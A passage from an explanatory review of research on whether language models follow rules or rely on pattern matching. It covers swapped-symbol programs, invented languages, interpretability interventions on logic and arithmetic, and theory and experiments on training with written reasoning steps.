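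The comparison with people is limited because Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. In the remaining trials, participants had no memorized answer to resist, so the experiment can't show how well people would resist one. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change.

### Plus signs that subtract

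Unlike riddles, computer programs leave almost no room for interpretation. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models short programs along with formal rules that define what every symbol does. The models had to work out the final value of each variable. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols swap meanings, so "+" subtracts, "−" adds, "<" means "greater than", and so on. Under these rules, a program that sets *x* to 9 and then *y* to *x* − 4 should end with *y* equal to 13.

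Another version replaces the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, a rarely seen alphabet. The rules have the same structure in both versions, but a model has learned strong associations with "+" and almost none with the letters. The table shows the percentage of programs that five of the models got right.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
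|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with written steps | 77 | 2 | 48 |

QwQ-32B failed mainly when the rules contradicted the symbols' usual meanings. If it were unable to use rules from its prompt, it should have failed with the unfamiliar symbols too. These results fit a model that can apply a rule but has a stronger habit that overrides it. However, a model could also handle the unfamiliar symbols by translating each one back into "+" or "−" and then running the program as usual, which is much easier than reasoning from the formal rules.

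The notation used for the rules also affected the scores. The figures above come from a notation that breaks each calculation into very small steps. With swapped meanings, QwQ-32B scored 7% in this notation and 71% in a coarser one. The models could generally match individual rules in either notation to plain English descriptions, so they had not simply failed to read them. A single score on a test like this is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can override a habit.

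Writing out the steps raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 25% to 77% when the symbols had their usual meanings. When the meanings were swapped, its accuracy was 2% with the steps and 5% without them. Writing out the steps doesn't by itself correct a misreading of the rules, because every step uses the same symbols and a model that treats "+" as addition can repeat the error on each line.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro made many errors on longer programs. On automatically generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with swapped ones. Length can cause errors even when the rules don't contradict what a model has learned. Asked to list every rule application and intermediate value for the short programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 32% with the usual meanings and 35% with swapped ones. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier,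 so these figures don't show how current models would do.

### Instructions for languages nobody speaks

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues used such conflicts to argue for the opposite conclusion in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. "Stochastic parrot" is a common label for a model that only recombines the word patterns in its training text. The researchers described invented languages to five models without showing any examples of correct output. If the models had only surface patterns to go on, they should not have been able to follow the descriptions.

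One task was to translate between two invented languages that use the same verb endings for different tenses:

| Ending | Meaning in the source language | Meaning in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | past | future |
| -jx | present | past |
| -kz | future | present |

To translate a past-tense verb, the model has to replace "-qw" with "-jx". If it copies the ending instead, the verb becomes future tense. A full translation has to satisfy about 15 such constraints, including some on word order and vocabulary. Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on occasionally matched the answer key exactly. The chance of doing so by luck is negligible, so even a few exact matches refute the claim that models can never follow such rules.

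The other results are weaker. All five models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but a model could do that by getting a few fragments right. A harder task had about 17 constraints and used numbers and punctuation in place of letters, so the correct output shared no characters with the prompt. Median similarity to the answer key, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

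A separate experiment tested whether the models merely repeat unusual text from the prompt. The researchers listed rare letter pairs and asked for a story, either in ordinary English or in a new language built from those pairs. Rare pairs typically made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output when it was asked to use the new language, but only 0.2% when it was asked for English. Listing the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make GPT-4o use them. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

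Models could also go against the tendency of neighbouring words to be related. They had to add an irrelevant second verb beside each main verb. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, the pairs became less similar in every model, but the models also marked fewer of the added verbs correctly.

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings taken from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about word boundaries and spaces, in a handful of unrelated passages. They also tried to predict how the correct translations would begin, using only the tokens that followed similar text in the collections. This worked for one of the 12 versions of the prompts, and only for a single token.

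These checks work best for OLMo, whose training data is public. Qwen3 and GPT-4o did better on the translations, but their training data is not public. Still, it seems unlikely that either had memorized translations between languages the researchers had just invented. A more serious limitation is that exact matches were rare. They show that a model can follow a long list of unfamiliar rules, but not that it does so reliably.

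### Rules worked out from examples

Some experiments require the model to work out the rule from examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) adapted for language models an experiment in which people learn the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". People see a few objects that vary in size, colour and shape, guess which are wudsy, learn the correct answers and go on to the next set. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both". The experiment used 112 rules, with about 75 objects for each. Nothing in the training text favours one meaning of "wudsy" over another, so the experiment tests rule learning with little conflict with what the model has already learned.

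On the last quarter of the objects, people were right 83.5% of the time, Gemma-7B (a small Google model) 84.0% and GPT-4 81.3%. GPT-4 did better than people on rules that use only words like "and", "or" and "not" (98.7% against 93.2%). It did worse when the rule compared objects with one another, for example "the same colour as a triangle".

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule as well as label the objects. For the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, which suggests that the stated rules at least partly reflected how it chose the labels. But the stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. GPT-4 tended to list descriptions of objects it had already seen. For "one of the smallest", it proposed a list that began with large objects and medium triangles and fitted only 35% of the known labels. It never found the true rule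 when that rule compared objects, and it also did badly on "one or the other, but not both". A model can therefore label new objects with high accuracy by using a long description that happens to cover most of the same objects as the rule.

People may do the same, since the original experiment did not produce usable statements of the rules they had in mind. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers, including their mistakes. The model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers on new lists of objects, more than the best earlier model, which had logical operations built in. A version fine-tuned on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so the close fit depended on training the model to imitate people. The fit carried over to 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, though these combined familiar elements. On two rules about majority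 and minority colours, which involved a new kind of element, the fine-tuning made almost no difference.

### Do people and models share a mechanism?

Studdiford and Lupyan propose that the similarities arise because people and models both match a situation, including its details, to patterns they already know. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the scene had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. The models' answers shifted similarly. Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled some of the models' attention heads. Disabling the heads that responded most to details such as "coffee" or "stew" made the models less like people, and had a larger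 effect than disabling the heads that responded to the structure of the scene.

In their view, this way of thinking suits everyday life, where the details usually matter. Formal tasks such as syllogisms are hard for people because they require ignoring the details, and people often solve them with diagrams or methods learned at school.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of the scene. When nearly everyone says that the stew gets warmer, they may be assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat it. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people tended to repeat their wrong answers when they saw the same question again, and could give reasons for them. This rules out carelessness as the main cause, but people who understood the question differently would answer just as consistently.

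People and models could share a pattern-matching mechanism even though they failed the riddles in opposite directions. Two systems that match patterns will make different mistakes if they have stored different patterns, and the models had memorized many of the riddles. Belief bias in the weaker models fits this idea well. The shared mistakes about artists and chemists fit it less directly, because Eisape and colleagues chose terms that gave neither people nor models familiar content to match.

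The best models are harder to explain by pattern matching. Even in the everyday scenes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that such models still rely on pattern matching but have learned, perhaps in later training, to form abstractions that suit the task. In the programs with swapped symbols, however, the familiar meaning of "+" was always wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 98% right. Pattern matching can explain this only if "use whatever definition the text provides" counts as a pattern, and a pattern that works for any symbol and any definition is hard to distinguish from a rule.

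## Evidence from inside models and from their training data

A model's answers alone are often not enough to determine whether it uses a rule, so some researchers have studied the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. Others have tried to identify the training documents an answer depends on.

### Probing, intervention and influence

Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for a token. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether an argument is valid. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "valid" if the total is positive. If the probe works on new text, the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. For example, probes have found traces of forward chaining in some deep networks, but this evidence is only correlational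 on its own.

In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it is running to see whether its answer changes. They can switch off a component (ablation) or replace its activations with those from a different text (patching). If patching in activations from a valid argument changes the answer from "invalid" to "valid", the component affects the answer, but researchers still have to work out what the component does.

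Influence functions estimate how an answer would have changed if one training document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would cost far too much, so the method uses an approximation:

influence of document *z* ≈ −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here θ is the model's weights, *L*(*z*) is its error on the document *z*, and *f* measures how strongly it favours the answer. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that would increase each quantity fastest, and *H* describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Extra training on *z* would shift the weights by an amount proportional to −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), and the formula gives the effect of that shift on the answer. This estimates a causal effect without an experiment, but it assumes that training reached a minimum of the error. Nobody can calculate *H* exactly for a model with billions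 of weights.

### The same argument in different words

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, wrote out deductions that had the same logical steps but dealt with unrelated topics, in several languages. They recorded a model's internal state *y*ₜ after each step and calculated how much it had changed since the previous one:

Δ*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁.

In Qwen3 models, internal states were most alike for texts on the same topic, while the changes between states were most alike for texts with the same logic, even if the topic and language differed. The researchers conclude that learning to predict the next token can be enough for a model to internalize logical structure.

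This evidence is correlational, since Zhou and colleagues did not alter the changes to see whether the model's reasoning would follow. The changes may be similar only because two deductions with the same logic have "if", "not" and "therefore" (or their translations) in the same places, and the model reacts to those words in similar ways. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps, the similarity between changes collapsed while the similarity between states remained. But shuffling also moves the logical words, so we would expect this result whether the model was tracking the logic or reacting to the words.

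Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, did intervene. Their models had to judge one-step arguments of four forms. With the rule "If the cube is little, then it is yellow", the forms are:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The cube is little | The cube is yellow | Yes |
| The cube is not little | The cube is not yellow | No |
| The cube is yellow | The cube is little | No |
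| The cube is not yellow | The cube is not little | Yes |

A model has to combine two features of the second premise to tell whether an argument is valid, because no single feature predicts validity. Half of the premises with "not" belong to valid arguments, and so do half of those that mention "little".

The researchers wrote 10,720 such arguments, using ordinary and invented words, rules with and without a negation, and 14 families of wording. One family uses "All trains are clean", another uses "Being little guarantees that the cube is yellow", and another uses "if P then W". They kept three families for testing. One begins with "Suppose that if", one begins with "Whenever", and one describes one set as a subset of another.

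They then searched for the smallest part of the activations that a model needs for this task. If *h* is the list of activations for a token and μ is its average over unrelated text, the intervention replaces *h* with

μ + *UU*ᵀ(*h* − μ).

The columns of *U* are a few directions in the space of possible activations. The formula keeps the variation along those directions and resets everything else to the average. The researchers adjusted *U* until the model's answers were as close as possible to its usual ones.

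Two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 activations per token, were enough for the model to judge arguments, as was one direction at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. With only these directions kept, the models still judged 99% of ordinary arguments correctly, and 96% of those with held-out wordings or invented words. Removing only these directions lowered accuracy on all three kinds to about 50%, which is chance, but hardly changed scores on factual questions, word recall and multiplication.

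So the evidence that these directions matter is causal, and it carries over between wordings. Directions found with sentences like "All trains are clean" also worked for "The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts". The models must convert quite different sentences into some common form. (The researchers held the three families out of their search, not out of the models' original training, so the models may have been familiar with such wordings.)

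One number per token can easily encode a verdict on validity, but hardly a whole argument. At about the same depth, probes could detect whether an argument was valid, and earlier layers needed more directions. The directions may therefore do little more than carry a finished verdict to the layers that produce the answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera make a stronger claim, suggesting that they have located "core machinery for logic". Their plots give this some support, because Gemma's activations also formed clusters that matched the four forms of argument.

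The models answered with "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so the directions might have represented only those two labels. This was apparently true in the last layer tested in Qwen, where removing the directions reduced accuracy to zero on factual questions that used the same labels but didn't reduce it when the labels were "A" and "B". The directions in the middle layers passed this check.

Longer deductions depended on more than these directions. On problems about invented categories that took up to three steps, accuracy fell both when the researchers removed the directions and when they kept only the directions. In an early version of these problems, every false statement was about a category that the premises never mentioned, so a model could get all 800 right without any deduction by answering "true" whenever the category appeared in the premises. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and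 73.6% on the corrected one.

### Attention heads that track roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing how a model arrives at an answer. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and asked it to complete a third. After "dog cup dog" and "tree pen tree", which are ABA, "fish lamp" should continue with "fish". The words were random, so associations between them could not help. The model got 95% right.

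The researchers propose that three groups of attention heads do the work:

1. Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Heads in late layers look up which word is the A or B in the unfinished example and output it.

To test the first step, the researchers compared examples such as "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog". Both end in "dog", but the final "dog" is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the early heads' output for that word from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer the other pattern would give. They used similar tests to identify the heads for the other two steps. When they switched off the most important heads of any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching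 off the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost no heads in those layers were left.

This is strong causal evidence that the model sorts words by role and then works with the roles. Yang and colleagues regard it as incompatible with the view that language models only do "approximate retrieval". But the task is much simpler than most deduction, since the model only has to notice which words are the same. The outputs of the early and middle heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also contained traces of the particular word, so they were not purely abstract. The researchers suggest that these traces might explain why content affects a model's reasoning, as it does in belief bias.

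*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports that small networks develop early heads of the same kind if their training data are diverse enough. To measure this, the researchers averaged the network's activations at the third word of ABA examples, and did the same for ABB examples. They then subtracted one average and added the other while the network processed a new prompt. The "flip rate" is the percentage of prompts for which the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

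| What the researchers varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different words, with two patterns | 100: 5% | 500: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The networks trained with 100 words and two patterns solved new problems correctly, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them from networks with a high flip rate. Yet they seem to have relied on statistics about individual words. When every word had a fixed role in training and the researchers then reversed those roles, such networks failed. When words had no fixed roles, training the networks long after their accuracy had levelled off eventually raised the flip rate sharply.

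Attention was unnecessary. A fully connected network also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. This result is compatible with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols, because these test problems used words from the training vocabulary in new combinations, which is an easier test than words the network has never encountered.

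### Words paired with positions

Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (October 2026) summarized a Yale report on research by linguist Tom McCoy. McCoy compared a model's symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots up close but a pattern from further away. The study is most likely the one McCoy and colleagues released in August 2026, which found that pairings of elements and positions could stand in for a model's internal states.

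The pairings solve a problem that any reasoner has. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" would have the same representation. McCoy and colleagues instead tested whether a network's activations fit the formula

*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + ...) + *b*.

Each *f* is a vector for an element, such as "P", and each *r* is a vector for a position, such as "condition of the rule". The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the element to its position. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the total to match the network's coordinates.

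The researchers fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and short computer programs. They then replaced the activations for each problem's content, in every layer, with values from the formula. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average. Even before the replacement, the model got only 76% of the syllogisms right.

The causal evidence comes from editing individual pairings. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. The researchers subtracted the pairing for "3" and added one for "8" in the same position, which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

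A network might still store "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items. To check this, the researchers fitted the formula without some pairings and tested whether it could predict the missing ones, which would be possible only if the network combined elements and positions in a regular way. The formula clearly beat chance on all six tasks except arithmetic.

Even so, the results concern how the model represents a problem, not how it solves one. The formula supplies the premises of a syllogism in an orderly form, but the rest of the network still has to find the conclusion, and McCoy and colleagues leave the question of how it does so to later work. They also think networks implement symbols only approximately. In one test, they trained decoders to reconstruct a sentence from a model's activations at the final full stop. The decoder for GPT-OSS reconstructed 71%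 of complex sentences from the real middle-layer activations, but 96% from the formula's cleaned-up version of them.

Their discussion includes a possible explanation for why small models fail on new combinations. A network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations it encounters in training. That would fit the letter-string networks that had practised shifting as a first step and as a second step but could not shift twice.

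### Arithmetic from many small heuristics

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, answer problems such as 226 − 68 directly. They patched in activations from other problems to find the components that matter most, which in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. They then narrowed the search to single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the later layers.

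One of these neurons responds strongly when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to features such as the first number being even. Combining such features narrows the possible answers. For example, an answer between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 can only be 158, 168 or 178.

The evidence is causal. Switching off the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems matching that heuristic by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. In a second test, the researchers used the numbers in each problem to predict which heuristics it should depend on, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. However, the list of heuristics is partly a human choice. The researchers drew it up by looking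 at the neurons' activity, and they counted a neuron as matching a heuristic if the overlap exceeded 60%.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more neurons with matching heuristics than the ones it got right, but those neurons contributed less in total to the correct answer. A procedure like column subtraction would not fail in this way. Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies from throughout its training, and heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was any good at arithmetic, so they did not replace an earlier method.

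These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes digit-by-digit methods hard to learn. The researchers note that models reading each digit separately might work differently. They also tested only direct prediction, and a model that writes out its working might add one column at a time.

The finding can be reconciled with the evidence for symbols. The edits by McCoy and colleagues show that GPT-OSS keeps track of which number stands where in −2 + 3 × −4, but it could still calculate the result with heuristics. The tasks also differ. To judge one-step arguments, a model needs to distinguish only four forms, whatever the content. Subtraction with numbers up to 1,000 has hundreds of thousands of cases, and a model without a general procedure for them needs many procedures that each cover some of them.

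### A map that fits any network

Causal tests can also mislead, depending on how researchers match a network to an algorithm. In a common method, researchers propose an algorithm and choose one of its intermediate results, such as whether the network has proved "careful" in the problem about Alice. They look for a map φ that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold that result. They swap those coordinates between two problems, convert back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish. If its answers change as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network uses the algorithm.

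Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions this method can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different problems produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the problem from the activations, calculate the intermediate result and put it in the new coordinates, so the match can come from computation done by the map rather than the network.

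The researchers demonstrated this with sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Ann". They found maps that perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights. They also found maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Researchers who allow any map will always find an algorithm. Linear maps, which only stretch, rotate and mix the activations, do not have this problem. Most studies use them, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't, so these studies may miss a real algorithm. One study found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the simplicity of the map may itself be evidence of a real algorithm.

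The findings about logic and roles stand up fairly well to this criticism. Yang and colleagues needed no map because they copied Llama3-70B's own activations from one prompt to another. Kean and Boix-Adsera kept or removed one or two linear directions, and McCoy and colleagues used a rigid formula that failed when they described the positions incorrectly. But many algorithms could fit each of these results, and none of the three studies traces how a model gets from premises to a conclusion in a multi-step proof.

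### The documents behind an answer

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to estimate which training documents most affected a model's answers. If the model answered reasoning questions by retrieving answers it had read, those documents should contain the answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often did state the answer. For simple mathematical problems they usually did not, and many instead showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. A document that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence the answers to others of the same kind.

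This is evidence against the simplest form of retrieval, but the model could have learned either the procedure itself from the worked solutions or only a set of heuristics that imitate it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* suggests the second possibility is a real concern, since models ended up with a collection of heuristics for subtraction even though their training data presumably included many explanations of it. The influence scores are also estimates, and retraining a model without the influential documents would test them directly.

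### From copying an example to combining definitions

Another way to study how training shapes reasoning is to test the same model at many points during its training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, did this with a task in which copying and combining lead to different answers. Each prompt defines endings for invented words:

| Description | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
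| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

By the definitions, the correct answer is "wug-or-nak", because "-or" means big and "-nak" means many. A model that copies the closest example, "big one zud", will answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so memorizing endings doesn't help.

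Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

To find out what controlled an answer, the researchers stopped the model from attending to chosen words at the moment it had to answer. Blocking the "-um" in the closest example had the larger effect on models that copied. Blocking the word "many" in the question had the larger effect on models that combined. The same measurement on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published copies from throughout its training, gave this timeline:

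| Training text so far | What changed |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion tokens | The word "many" began to affect the answer more than the closest example did |
| About 1.5 trillion tokens | Accuracy with four choices rose above chance (1.8 trillion on a second set of problems) |
| About 3.6 trillion tokens | The model could write the missing form without being shown any choices |

Well before its accuracy rose, the model could copy the new word, recall each ending and write combinations that the prompt had shown, but it could not yet put the parts together in a new way. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown no progress for about a trillion tokens of training.

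The blocking experiments give causal evidence about what controls an answer at a given moment, but the order of events over training was only observed, and it varies. Of 16 other published model series, four clearly learned the task, and two of those, OLMo-3 and Comma, followed the same order by every criterion. An older OLMo model relied consistently on the question only after its accuracy had begun to rise. When the researchers trained a model directly on the task, the shift to relying on the question came at the same time as the accuracy gain or after it. So the shift often comes before the new ability during pre-training, but the ability does not depend on that order.

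Yang and colleagues then tried to produce the change by training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on another billion tokens of natural text in which authors define a term and later use it. The model kept copying. In a smaller version, they penalized the attention heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost ignored the closest example. This removed the shortcut, but the model still could not write the correct form.

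After training on invented documents that defined endings and then required them, the model did begin to write the missing forms. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote real documents as exercises in using newly defined labels. After this training, the model was better at classifying texts when a prompt gave the labels unfamiliar meanings, but it was no better at finding the right ending for "big many wug".

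## When training on written steps produces step-by-step inference

A model can write out steps without working through them one at a time. In the "mirage" experiments, networks often followed the most similar training example instead. Other networks have learned to combine written steps in new ways, so the result may depend on how the steps in the training data are written.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that whether training on written steps produces step-by-step inference depends on how far back a model has to look to write the next token. If a few recent tokens are enough, the model learns to infer step by step. If the next token depends on most of the preceding text, the model matches patterns instead. They regard the two behaviors as ends of a spectrum, with many models in between.

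### Traces as paths in a graph

Suppose the next token in a trace depends only on the last *c* tokens. We can then draw a de Bruijn graph, with a node for every possible stretch of *c* tokens. An edge leads from one node to another if dropping the oldest token from the first stretch and adding a valid next token gives the second. Every trace is a path from a starting node to an answer. A model that has learned all the edges can produce a trace that wasn't in its training data, because it has learned each step separately.

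For a small example, suppose every trace is a rising list of whole numbers that starts at 1 and ends at 20, such as 1, 7, 12, 20. The current number alone determines which numbers may come next, so *c* is 1. The graph has 190 edges, one from each number to each larger one. A trace can include or skip each of the 18 numbers between 1 and 20, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible traces.

The first theorem limits how many traces a learner has to see. Let |*E*| be the number of edges and ε the fraction of traces we are willing to miss, where a missed trace is one with at least one step that never occurred in training. If the training traces are a uniformly random sample of all traces, then

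expected number of training traces needed ≤ |*E*| / ε.

With ε at 5%, the example needs at most 190 / 0.05 = 3,800 traces, which is less than 1.5% of the total.

To prove the bound, suppose that a fraction *p* of all traces use a certain edge. The chance that *t* random traces all lack it is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, so on average this edge adds at most *p*(1 − *p*)ᵗ to the missed fraction. The sum of this quantity over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on is 1, whatever *p* is. A rare edge takes longer to turn up, but fewer traces use it, and the two effects cancel. The total for all edges is therefore |*E*|, and a standard inequality turns this into the bound.

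Theorem 3 in the paper shows that short traces can cover every edge even when the longest trace is much longer. The longest trace in the example goes through every number and has 19 steps. But the step from 7 to 12 also occurs in the three-step trace 1, 7, 12, 20, and 156 traces of at most three steps cover all 190 edges. In general, if there are *V* different tokens, the longest trace has at least *c*(*V* − 2*m* + 1) steps, where *m* is a whole number that limits how many starting points and answers the graph may have. Traces of at most 2*c* + 1 steps still cover every edge, because it takes at most *c* steps to reach any edge, one to cross it and at most *c* more to reach an answer. With *c* = 2, *V* = 100 and *m* = 2, the longest trace has at least 194 steps, but traces of up to five steps are enough.

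The bound on the number of traces holds for any graph of this kind without loops. The result about length holds only if the graph orders its nodes in a particular way, roughly by the sum of the numbers assigned to their tokens. A real reasoning task may not have this property.

### What networks learn from the edges

Both theorems describe what the training data contain, and a network could be trained on every step without learning to combine them. Nadgir and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on traces from many such graphs, with the nodes in random order. The number of traces the networks needed rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of edges, at about seven per edge, against a theoretical limit of 20. In the most extreme case, a network learned more than 95% of the paths after training on about one in 100 billion of them. Networks trained only on short traces could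 also produce much longer ones. The test was fairly lenient, since a path counted as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

In a further experiment, the researchers split each trace into blocks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens and renamed the tokens by a different fixed scheme in each block. The underlying graph was unchanged, but the same step looked different in different blocks, which increased the number of visible edges. A learner that worked out the renaming would have needed no extra traces. The networks did not work it out, and needed far more traces, about as many as the larger number of visible edges would predict.

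Step-by-step inference in this sense means combining familiar steps, each of which may itself be a memorized pattern. This helps explain two earlier failures. The letter-string networks' training examples never included one shift following another, and those for the GPT-2 that added digit by digit never included 4 + 4 + 1. A general rule would have supplied the missing connection in both cases.

### Restating the equation after every step

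Few real tasks have traces in which a handful of recent tokens determine the next one. Regularly writing down the current state of the problem, meaning everything the remaining steps depend on, can give a trace this property. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 50,000 equations, most of which take 3 to 10 operations to solve and none more than 12. One of their examples is −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122.

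| Operation | Equation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Subtract 10 from both sides | −4(2*x* + 13) = −132 |
| Divide both sides by −4 | 2*x* + 13 = 33 |
| Subtract 13 from both sides | 2*x* = 20 |
| Divide both sides by 2 | *x* = 10 |

One version of the model learned to write both columns, restating the equation after every operation. Another learned to write only the operations and then the answer. Others restated the equation after every two to seven operations, and one answered without writing any steps.

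| Training traces | Correct answers (%) | Share of correct answers that followed wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equation restated after every operation | 97.3 | 0 |
| Equation never restated | 58.7 | 16.6 |
| No written steps | 56.4 | – |

Writing the operations without the equations was hardly better than writing no steps. In the example, a model that restates the equation only has to divide 20 by 2 in the last step. A model that has written only "subtract 10", "divide by −4" and so on must apply all four operations to the original −122 at once to write "10", which is nearly the same task as answering directly.

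Traces with the equations are longer, which gave the model more text to train on. When the researchers cut its training set to 24,536 problems to equalize the amount of text, its accuracy was almost the same, so the extra text probably doesn't explain why it did better. Its accuracy was mostly stable for problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in training, and dropped significantly beyond that. Restating the equation therefore did not produce the extrapolation from short traces to much longer ones that the theory describes for idealized graphs.

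To test whether the written equations determined the answers, Nadgir and colleagues replaced the equation in a half-finished trace with one from another problem. Models that often restated the equation tended to ignore everything before the replacement and solve the new equation correctly. This is direct causal evidence that these models work from what they have written. When a model never restated the equation, its trace and answer were only loosely connected, and it could reach the right answer after writing operations that didn't lead to it.

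### Why restating makes a model easier to derail

A model that relies on its latest line will also carry forward any mistake in that line. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by occasionally replacing the model's next operation with a random one, such as "divide both sides by 5". This doesn't change the solution, because the operation applies to both sides, but the model has to continue from an equation it would not have produced itself. The table shows what percentage of 1,000 test problems two of the models each solved.

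| Chance of a random operation at each step | Restated every time | Never restated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.3 | 58.7 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 47.3 |
| 30% | 19.0 | 42.8 |

Even the 33.3% overstates how well the first model handled random operations, because none had occurred in about three quarters of the problems it solved. The second model was less affected largely because it relied little on its steps. With random operations, up to 35% of its correct answers followed wrong steps, compared with at most 3% for the model that always restated the equation. Models that restated the equation less often were also more likely to recover from a mistake in one equation when they wrote the next. Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing out the state at moderate intervals to balance accuracy and robustness.

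The fragility may be less fundamental than the test suggests. The training traces never included a wrong turn, so the model never saw one undone. Some random operations also produced equations full of fractions, which must have been rare in training. A model that applies each step correctly to familiar equations could fail on these because the arithmetic is unfamiliar, and more varied training might help.

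### Stories and larger models

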